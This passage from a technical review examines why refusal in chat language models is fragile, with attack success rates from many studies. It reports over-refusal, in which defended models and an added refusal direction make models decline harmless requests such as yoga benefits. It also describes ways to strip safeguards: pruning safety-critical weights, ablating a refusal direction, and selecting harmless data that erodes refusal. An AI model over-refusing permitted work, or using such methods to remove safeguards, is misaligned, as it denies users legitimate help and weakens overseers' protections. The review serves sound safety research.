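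Lyu and colleagues later found that this protection was weaker when harmful text appeared further into the answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a version of the 2024 method that always used 50 harmful tokens. The ASR was 3.8–20.9% with harmful text at the start of the answer, depending on the length of the text, and 18.4–34.3% with harmful text at later positions, even after a refusal had begun. Training that also covered later positions lowered the second range to 2.7–5.9% and left the first about the same, at 6.5–21.2%. The model seems to have learned to recover mainly at the positions covered in training.

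Bach and colleagues' remedy, completion training, penalizes tokens favored by the base model in harmful answers and trains the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the aligned model. For answers with a harmful beginning, it cut the attack success rate from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by little more than a point. The 2024 recovery training was almost as effective on the Llama-2 model, with a rate of 0.8%. The other three models are newer and were much more vulnerable than Llama-2 before completion training, so shallow alignment was not limited to early chat models.

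### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

The other remedy in the 2024 paper leaves the aligned model alone and changes how fine-tuning treats it. If the first few tokens matter most, a fine-tuning service can limit how far their probabilities move. Qi and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss at position t with

−(2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log(π(token)/π_aligned(token)) )

where π is the model in training, π_aligned is the frozen original, and β_t sets how strict the limit is at that position. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all the rest.

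At the start of fine-tuning, the original and fine-tuned models agree, so the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, its gradient shrinks. When the token is ten times as likely, a β of 2 leaves only 2% of the ordinary gradient, while a β of 0.1 leaves 89%. The opening of the answer, which has the higher β, soon stops changing, while the rest can continue to adapt.

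This loss reduced the ASR after training on the 100 harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma. It also reduced Llama's score after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%, but did not reduce Gemma's. Applying the strict limit only to the opening mattered. With a β of 2 throughout the answer, Llama's mathematics score fell to 2.1%, and with a β of 0.1 throughout, the ASR after harmful training was 86.2%.

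However, the special loss contributed little to the results on harmless data. Qi and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and this slow start alone reduced the ASR after training on Samsum from 23.4% to 3.8%. Adding the special loss reduced it only slightly further, to 3.2%, and the special loss without the slow start left it at 23.1%. On harmful data, the slow start alone did not help (89.4%), the special loss alone reduced the ASR to 29.1%, and the two together reduced it to 4.6%. A service that expects only honest customers could get most of the benefit from the slow start alone. Someone who has the weights can avoid both measures by choosing their own training method.

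A later method extends the protection to the whole answer but limits it to certain words. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens, such as "I", "cannot" and "but", that an aligned model used more than its base model did when answering harmful requests. During fine-tuning, they kept the model's probabilities for these tokens close to their original values at every position. ASRs on HarmBench were 13.5–29.5% across their tests, which included training data with up to 10% harmful examples.

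Wang and colleagues also tested the tokens' influence directly. Raising the logits of the 50 tokens by 5 at every step cut Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate (ASR) from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had no such effect. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the ASR only from 33.5% to 41.5%. This modest increase suggests that the model can often refuse in other words, though Wang and colleagues take it as evidence that the model can't easily do so.

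### Deciding before replying

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) takes as given that a short stretch of text determines the rest of an answer, and tries to put this to good use. The model first assesses the user's intent in writing, then states whether it will comply or refuse, then replies. In the simpler of two versions, reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 if the decision matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful and the reply isn't empty, so training needs no judge.

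The tests used conversations that approached a harmful request over several turns. The average safety rate rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. Asking for the assessment and decision without training raised the rate to 66.3% on Llama and 71.8% on Qwen, so training accounted for most of the gain on Llama but slightly less than half on Qwen.

Over-refusal also rose sharply. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On XSB, a similar set, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. The paper calls this drawback modest, which seems like an understatement because both models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB.

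The explicit decision mattered more than the assessment. When the researchers removed the decision line from the Llama version and retrained the model, it became less safe than the undefended model against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less, but made over-refusal worse. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment and most strongly around the decision, after which the effect faded. The alignment is therefore still shallow in a sense, but the critical part is now the decision. When harmful text followed a decision to refuse, the protection weakened gradually on Llama and quickly on Qwen.

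### What the account leaves unexplained

A model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before it writes the first word of its answer. Shallow alignment describes what happens once the answer has begun, so it doesn't explain how the model makes this distinction or why it sometimes mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. Making refusal openings more likely can increase these mistakes, as the results on XSTest and XSB illustrate.

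The account also explains harmful fine-tuning only partly. If lack of depth were the whole problem, recovery training should have protected the model much better than it did. A model can refuse even far into an answer while still relying on weights that a few updates can change. The opening words show whether the model is refusing or complying, but processing inside the network determines which it does, and some evidence suggests this happens in the late layers. A fixed opening phrase can restore refusals after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning sometimes leaves much of the model's ability to refuse intact.

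## How small is the part of the network that refusal depends on?

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B for *safety-critical weights*, which are weights whose removal would weaken refusal but leave utility mostly intact. These are hard to isolate because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, and many weights contribute to both understanding and refusal.

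### Scoring each weight

The search starts with the SNIP score, which comes from research on making networks smaller. For each weight W, the score is

|W · ∇L|

where L is the loss on a given answer and ∇L is its gradient with respect to that weight. Setting a weight to zero moves it by a distance of |W|, so multiplying by the gradient estimates how much the loss would change. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4 gets a score of 0.2. This is only an estimate, since the gradient may change on the way to zero.

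Wei and colleagues averaged each weight's scores over 128 harmful requests paired with refusals to get a refusal score, and over 128 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers to get a utility score. They took the weights with the highest refusal scores and discarded any that also had a high utility score, an operation called a set difference. In the made-up example below, there are five weights, and the top two for each score count as important.

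| Weight | Value | Gradient, refusals | Gradient, ordinary answers | Refusal score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| D | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| E | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A and B matter most for refusals, and B and D matter most for ordinary answers, so the set difference leaves only A. B has the highest refusal score, but removing it would also damage ordinary answers. C has the steepest gradient on refusals, but its value is already so close to zero that removing it would change little.

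Other work has reused the set difference. SafePatching uses it to combine two patches, and *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) applies it with a different importance score.

Wei and colleagues also developed a matching low-rank method. For each weight matrix, it finds the patterns that account for most of the output, one set for refusals and another for ordinary answers. It then removes the part of the refusal patterns that is at right angles to the ordinary ones. Like a LoRA update, this can change every weight in a matrix, but only in a few independent ways.

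### Removing the weights

Removing 2.41% of the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests from 0% to 92%. Removing 1.72% of the 13B model's weights raised it to 96%. When the researchers removed less than 1% of the 7B model's weights, the model still refused most plain harmful requests, with ASRs of 6–21% in the best runs, but the ASR under hostile conditions was already 84–97%.

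The loss of utility was larger than it looks. The 7B model's average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% to 51%, but guessing would score about 37.5%, since three of the tasks have two options and three usually have four. The model therefore lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The researchers used a keyword judge, so the 92% may include some garbled answers.

The low-rank results are better evidence of fragility. An update of rank 6, out of a possible 4,096, raised the 7B model's ASR to 71% and left its accuracy at 58%. The often-quoted 2.5% is the maximum rank of the updates in this comparison, about 100 for the 7B model. Safety was harder to remove from the 13B model without reducing accuracy. Updates of rank 120 out of 5,120 produced ASRs of 30–41% with accuracy at 60–62%, or 91% with accuracy at 52%.

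Without the set difference, which excludes weights important for utility, removing the weights with the highest refusal scores cut the 7B model's accuracy to about 35%, no better than guessing. Using only the opening words of refusals to find the weights worked as well as using complete refusals, which fits the account of shallow alignment.

Information about whether a request is harmful is spread much more widely through the model than the safety-critical weights are. The 7B model has 1,024 attention heads, the components that let each token draw on earlier ones. For about half of them, a simple classifier could use the head's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with more than 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of utility, removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the isolated weights did. Refusal can apparently depend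 on far fewer places in a model than those that contain information about harm.

### Freezing the weights

If refusal depends on a few percent of the weights, an obvious defense is to freeze them during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores. The table shows the resulting attack success rates.

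| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only against the smallest amount of training, and even then, lowering the ASR to 34% required freezing about half the weights. The ASR without freezing is surprisingly high compared with the 16.1% that the 2023 fine-tuning study measured after training the same model on Alpaca, although that study used a stricter judge. The difference in judges doesn't affect comparisons within the table, because every run in it used the same one.

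Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. A frozen weight keeps its value, but its effect depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a frozen weight of 0.5 multiplies an activation of 4, adding 2 to the score for refusing. If training changes earlier weights so that the activation falls to 1, the frozen weight adds only 0.5. Other weights could also start to subtract 3 from the score, outweighing the frozen weight's contribution. Wei and colleagues did not trace such a pathway in the model, but inferred it because freezing weights failed to preserve safety.

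A model that no longer refuses may still have its safety-critical weights intact. Resetting them to their old values would then achieve nothing, so methods that repair individual neurons have to allow for this possibility. A successful patch may instead need to counteract changes elsewhere in the network or create a new mechanism for refusal.

Later studies of freezing weights have conflicting results. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which freezing did preserve safety. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports success, but with far more of the network frozen. The researchers trained only the 10% of weights least connected to safety, on news classification, medical questions or mathematics. Across three models,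 the attack success rate on HarmBench rose by 0.1–1.1 points. Training a random 10% of the weights raised it by 8.8–11.4 points and improved task performance by about the same amount as training the selected weights.

These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, who never froze more than 67% of the weights. Removing a few percent of the weights can break refusal, but so can changing many of the others. Preventing damage may therefore require protecting much more of the network than the safety-critical weights. However, the successful test used only harmless tasks, and training on harmful answers would push much harder against refusal.

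### Do different searches find the same weights?

Many researchers take it as settled that safety depends on few weights. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites several studies of neurons for the claim that safety relies on less than 1% of a model's parameters. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite studies in which removing 1–5% of neurons weakened safety. They propose gradually removing safety-critical neurons and retraining the model to refuse without them, so that refusal spreads over more of the network.

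Newer models also have weights that matter unusually much for refusal, but the effect varies. Qi, Wu and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying its effect on a judge's estimate of safety by the typical spread of the weights, rather than by the weight's own size. They added random noise to the top 1% of weights by this score, the top 1% by SNIP score, or a random 1%. The table gives ASRs on HarmBench.

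| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Top 1% by SNIP | Top 1% by new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its blocks for each token. Even with noise in 5% of its weights, its ASR reached only 36.2% with the new score and 20.0% with SNIP. The Llama results therefore don't fully carry over to this model, though one model of this type isn't enough to show that the design makes refusal more robust.

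The same few percent of weights can also be enough to add refusal. Training only the top 1% of weights by the new score for 100 steps cut the ASR of the Llama-3-8B base model from 41.2% to 7.4%. Training a random 1% on the same safety data cut it only to 34.8%. This is encouraging for small patches, but the result may not carry over to aligned models that have lost the ability to refuse, since the base model had never learned it.

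Researchers disagree about where the important weights are. Qi, Wu and colleagues found many of them in the middle layers of ordinary models, especially in one kind of attention matrix, and in the late layers of mixture-of-experts models. *Localizing Safety Alignment* used a different test, copying weights from aligned models into their base models. Weights from the MLP layers, which process each token separately, transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as attention weights. In five of six sequences, copying in more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusal. A weight's effect therefore depends on which others are present, which scoring each weight on its own can miss.

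Li, Su and colleagues tested whether the important weights are a fixed property of a model by repeating the search with ten sets of harmful requests. When they selected the top 1% of weights by SNIP score in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 29% of the weights that turned up in at least one search turned up in every search. That share fell to 18% after they excluded the top 2% for utility.

Ten random selections of 1% would have almost no weights in common, so an overlap of 0.18 still indicates a shared core. But the rest of the selection depends on the requests. When each set of requests covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP searches with more similar requests tended to select more of the same weights. Low overlap doesn't contradict the removal experiments, since several sets of weights might each be enough to break refusal, but it is a problem for any defense that protects one fixed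 list of weights.

### One direction in the activations

Refusal can also depend on a small part of a model's activations. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of activations. A *direction* is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list, and every list contains some amount of it.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found, in each model, one direction in its internal activations that strongly affected refusal. Removing this direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they would normally refuse, with little change in their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

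Even in these early results, removing one direction did not always eliminate refusal. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B's ASR on HarmBench was 79.9% without its standard system prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70B model, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Llama-2 system prompt contains safety instructions, which may have restored much of the refusal, although Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's wording alone did not explain the difference. Qwen models showed no such pattern.

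The direction is still useful for measuring refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses it to track refusal inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, after checking that adding and removing it had the expected effects.

### Is one direction enough?

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Mixtures of up to about five independent directions also controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number grew. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more of these directions than smaller ones. In Gemma-2-2B, some directions had separate effects. Removing one left the others almost unchanged, and removing several weakened refusal more than removing one. This is good evidence that refusal does not depend on a single direction, but five is still tiny compared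 with the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions of the Qwen models.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Removing the direction for safety refusals left about 30–50% of the refusals unrelated to safety. But removing a component drawn from all eleven kinds eliminated 70–87% of refusals across three models, so the kinds seem to share much of their mechanism.

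The directions looked even more alike when Joad and colleagues added them to a model. They used a test set on which the unmodified model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. On Gemma-2-9B, adding any of the eleven directions raised both rates to at least 92%. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said it didn't understand. A patch that only pushes a model along one of these directions would therefore probably prevent harmful answers but also cause needless refusals.

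The most recent comparison, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), found large differences between three models after removing a single direction from each. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The study intervened in one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues had intervened in all of them, so the smaller drop in Llama may partly reflect a weaker intervention.

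Llama also became worse at judging whether actions were right or wrong, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. The changes in the other two models were no larger than a random intervention could produce. In OLMo-3, the representation of moral content formed during pretraining, while the refusal direction formed mostly in later training. This may be why that model could stop refusing and still judge right and wrong as well as before. Refusal in Llama appears to draw on a broader range of moral content, which would make it harder to remove without affecting moral judgment.

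In GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, no single direction was enough to remove refusal. The best candidate reversed 4% of refusals. Another eliminated 88%, but only by making the model incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to refusal being spread across the model's reasoning. If that is right, results from older chat models may overstate how easily refusal can be removed from reasoning models, but GPT-OSS-20B is the only reasoning model in the comparison.

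Even where one direction is enough, many parts of the network may produce it. In OLMo-3, the most important attention head supplied only 11.7% of the heads' combined contribution to the refusal decision, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The MLP layers also contributed. Refusal in that model involves few directions but depends on many weights, so a fault in it could start in many places.

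## Why does training on harmless data damage refusal?

A direction is a pattern of changes to a model's weights. If refusal depends on only a few directions in a model with billions of weights, training on an unrelated task should almost never disturb it. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculated how small the disturbance should be. If an update points in a random direction, the average share of its squared length that falls within any d chosen directions is d/n, where n is the number of weights. For 100 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, that share is one in 80 million.

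Actual fine-tuning does much more damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 85.7%.

Training updates aren't random, so their frequent damage to refusal needs an explanation. One possibility is that certain harmless examples push the model directly away from refusing. Another is that training starts in a safe direction and then turns toward one that weakens refusal. A third is that training disrupts the step between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. Some researchers instead attribute the damage to the training settings.

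### Curvature and Fisher information

The slope of a loss is how fast the loss rises as a weight changes, and *curvature* is how fast the slope changes. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the curvature determines how much a small move raises the loss. Moving a distance x raises the loss by about ½λx², where λ is the curvature. If x is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 when λ is 100 (a sharp valley) and by 0.0005 when λ is 0.1 (a flat one).

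A model's curvature can be high in one direction and low in another. The *Fisher information matrix*, F, gives the curvature in every direction at once. The loss in this case is the KL divergence between the original model's answers to harmful requests and the changed model's answers. It is zero at the original weights and can't be negative, so those weights lie at the bottom of a valley. For a small weight update Δ,

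KL(original‖changed) ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ, where F = average of g gᵀ

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, and the average runs over the answers that the original model would give.

A model with two weights, a and b, might refuse with probability σ(3a + b) and otherwise comply. With both weights at zero, it refuses half the time, and F has the rows (2.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). In the direction (3, 1), both weight changes raise the probability of refusal, and the curvature is 2.5. In the direction (1, −3), their effects cancel out, and the curvature is zero. These directions are the eigenvectors of F, and their curvatures are its eigenvalues. If a few eigenvalues make up nearly all of their total, F is approximately *low-rank*, and only a few directions affect refusal much.

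### Conflicting gradients

One training step on an example z, with a learning rate of η, lowers the loss on another text z′ by approximately

η · (∇loss(z) · ∇loss(z′))

The dot in the brackets means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. For gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 3) the sum is 5, so learning one text makes the other more likely. For (2, 1) and (1, −3) it is −1, so learning one makes the other less likely. *Gradient conflict* means that the sum is negative when one text is a harmless example and the other is a refusal.

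He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked harmless Alpaca examples by how strongly their gradients favored harmful answers over refusals. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples. The attack success rate was 66.5% with the highest-ranked examples, 13.0% with random ones and 3.8% with the lowest-ranked. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the worst harmless examples did as much damage as harmful ones. The comparison with refusals was essential to the ranking, because when they ranked examples only by similarity to harmful answers, the lowest-ranked did about as much damage as the highest-ranked.

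The damaging examples were often lists or mathematics, but the subject of the data alone doesn't determine whether it damages refusal. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, running each combination three times. Alpaca raised the ASR by at least ten points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Mathematics problems and medical questions mostly had little effect, except that mathematics raised the ASR of OLMo-2-13B by 23–35 points.

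Guo and colleagues tested whether choosing low-conflict training examples prevents the damage. They selected these examples from Alpaca in two ways and used them to train the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra refusal training. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after training on 100 examples.

| Extra refusal training | Random examples | Low conflict, He and colleagues' ranking | Low conflict, another ranking |
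|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, so Guo and colleagues understate the role of conflict when they call the damage comparable in their introduction. But ASRs above 50% are good evidence that strong conflict isn't necessary. He and colleagues measured only 3.8%, even though both studies used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The models and safety tests were different.

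A ranking made before training also becomes less reliable as training proceeds, because the gradients change with the weights. An example that doesn't conflict with refusal at the first step may do so at the twentieth.

### A path that bends toward refusal

Springer and colleagues built their explanation on this change in the gradient. They proved results about models that meet three conditions, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

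1. *Low-rank sensitivity:* the curvature of the refusal loss is concentrated in a few directions.
2. *Initial orthogonality:* the first gradient of the new task has almost no component in those directions.
3. *Curvature coupling:* as training moves the weights, the gradient turns toward those directions.

Let t be the amount of training, meaning the learning rate times the number of steps. Early in training, the weights have moved by

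−t · g + (t²/2) · Hg + smaller terms

where g is now the first gradient of the new task and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task's loss. Hg gives the change in the gradient as the weights move along g. The first term misses the sensitive directions because of the second condition, but the third condition means that the second term does not. Movement in the sensitive directions therefore grows with t². The refusal loss grows with the square of that movement, which gives a fourth-power law:

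refusal loss ≥ constant · t⁴

For example, suppose a model has a skill weight a and a refusal weight s, both starting at zero, and the new task's loss is −a + 0.2·a·s. The slope with respect to s is 0.2a, which is zero at first, so training initially changes only a. As a grows, the slope becomes positive and training lowers s, which has fallen by about 0.1 at training time t = 1 and by about 0.4 at t = 2. If the refusal loss has a curvature of 10 in that direction, it rises from 0.05 at t = 1 to 0.8 at t = 2, a 16-fold increase from doubling the training time.

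The law assumes that the original model already gives exactly the ideal answers to harmful requests, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on the curvature. It also assumes that training follows a smooth path of infinitely small steps, whereas real training uses batches of examples and adaptive step sizes. Finally, it assumes that the weights stay close to where they started.

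The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error that may be as large as a constant times t³, which can exceed the t⁴ term when t is small. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. A tighter limit on the error might be enough to prove the law, but the published argument doesn't establish it for early training, the period it is meant to describe.

Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory but didn't measure how the refusal loss grew over time or how strong the curvature coupling was. They estimated F from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. Some of that concentration is automatic, since 100 gradients can't span more than 100 directions. The paper's description of the damage as "structurally inevitable" applies only where all three conditions hold.

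They also calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for models fine-tuned on seven datasets. With full-parameter fine-tuning, openly harmful answers, bad medical advice and risky financial advice all had high scores and did a lot of damage. But the score didn't predict the damage from the most relevant dataset here, the 100 harmless Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had ranked as most damaging. Those examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, even though their overlap was similar to that of milder datasets. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness.

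The one detailed record of drift during training only partly fits the curvature account. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They measured movement along a "danger direction", the weight update that results from training on harmful answers. As this movement rose from 0 to 6, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. Harm grew faster than movement, as the curvature account predicts, but movement was fastest at the start, when the account predicts it should barely have begun. This doesn't directly refute the account, because the danger direction may not match the sensitive directions of F.

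Longer training doesn't reliably do more damage either. Fraser and colleagues noted that one earlier study found slightly less harm after five passes through the data than after one, while another found more harm with more passes. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the model that reached an ASR of 85.7% after 100 examples reached only 74.8% when trained on 5,000. The fourth-power law describes how damage begins and doesn't predict how large it will finally be.

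### A broken link between recognition and refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that safety alignment mainly teaches it to route those representations to a refusal. In their *output-routing* account, training on harmless data leaves the representations largely intact and disrupts the routing near the output.

The extra refusal training brought the attack success rate (ASR) of both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 0% but gave little protection against later fine-tuning. After full-parameter fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR was 60–86% for every version of Llama and 64–72% for every version of Qwen. A version of Llama aligned with DPO did no better, with its ASR rising from 0% to 67.0%.

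The damage to Llama was less selective than the paper suggests. In the run that ended with an ASR of 85.7%, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Qwen is a clearer case of fragility because its ASR rose from 0% to 72.4% in the equivalent run, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%.

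To locate the damage, Guo and colleagues estimated F separately for refusals and for answers to science questions. After fine-tuning, F's largest eigenvalue for one of the last layer's MLP matrices had grown 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers. In the middle layers, the curvature for refusals kept falling. They conclude that training on harmless data selectively sharpens the refusal pathway near the output.

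But the sharpening could be a result of weaker refusal instead of its cause. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from gradients on fixed refusal texts, and these gradients grow as the model becomes less likely to produce those texts. In the two-weight example, this estimate is 10(1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. It rises from 0.001 when p is 0.99 to 2.5 when p is 0.5. Anything that made refusals less likely would therefore tend to raise the estimate. That effect doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the last layers may still be special.

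The researchers next decoded each layer's activations into words. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. They then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same request. Copying the aligned model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the point where the answer begins restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. Copying in the other direction reversed the preference.

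The 96.9% figure is weak evidence about where the damage occurred. Only a rescaling step and the output matrix come after the last layer, so copying that layer's activations practically copies the prediction, and would work wherever in the network the damage was. The effect of patching did increase with depth, which is better evidence that late layers contribute.

Cao and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the broader claim that models still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to 138 fine-tuned copies. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in every copy as in the original models, even in a copy that complied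 with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last formatting token before the answer. In copies whose ASR had risen by at least ten points, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other copies. The more the ASR had risen, the less separation remained. Only the harmful requests had moved, toward the harmless side. A probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, but these results make it unlikely that harmless training simply erases the distinction. A few refusals can reverse the damage, which suggests the same.

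However, Cao and colleagues found that in five of the eight models the change was visible by the halfway point of the network, not just at the end. As in the Qwen3-8B run, much of the internal change also came before the visible damage. After 25 of 200 training steps, the median separation had already fallen to 50%, close to its final 45%, but the ASR had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

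### Do LoRA and flatter training help?

If sharp curvature makes refusal fragile, training methods that limit or avoid such curvature should help preserve refusal. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). ASAM first shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors flat regions, where small weight changes raise the loss only slightly. The table shows attack success rates after training on Alpaca.

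| Model and extra refusal training | 100 examples: full / ASAM / LoRA | 5,000 examples: full / ASAM / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 75.4% / 63.3% / 2.4% | 71.2% / 68.5% / 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 examples | 85.7% / 77.6% / 24.5% | 74.8% / 67.3% / 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 examples | 59.6% / 42.1% / 11.0% | 67.6% / 49.4% / 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 63.6% / 32.7% / 4.5% | 57.9% / 60.3% / 9.1% |
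| Qwen, 256 examples | 72.4% / 18.7% / 0.1% | 69.4% / 52.1% / 21.2% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 examples | 67.5% / 24.5% / 2.5% | 57.6% / 34.2% / 16.7% |

LoRA helped much more than ASAM, especially with 100 examples. It also preserved utility, with MMLU scores after 100 examples close to or above their starting values. But LoRA restricts the whole weight update, so its success doesn't show that sharpness was the problem. ASAM is a more direct test of that idea, and its benefit was modest on Llama and uneven on Qwen. It is still an imperfect test, because it favors weights where the loss on the harmless training data is flat, and the refusal loss could still be sharp there.

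### Are the training settings to blame?

Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that badly chosen training settings could cause unintended safety failures. In 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed poor settings as the main explanation for the damage to refusal. Beyond Llama-2, they found that better settings reduced the attack success rate (ASR) after training on Dolly from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. Keeping a running average of the weights during training lowered the rates to 3.1% and 1.5%, respectively. Across their models, the ASR tended to rise with the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights.

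For full-parameter fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, which Kim and colleagues give as an example of a high rate. Llama's MMLU scores also suggest that the training was harsh. After 5,000 examples they were 28–31%, barely better than guessing and too low for the model to be worth deploying. The collapse after 100 examples should therefore be read as what can happen under aggressive training.

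A lower learning rate doesn't remove the problem. Cao and colleagues used 0.00002 for full-parameter fine-tuning on 1,600 examples of general or coding instructions, and the attack success rate still reached 53–84% for Llama-3.1-8B and 41–71% for Qwen3-8B. Training settings also can't fully explain the damage, because they help determine how far the weights move but not why the same movement so often reduces refusal more than utility.

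### Is refusal in a sharp region or a flat one?

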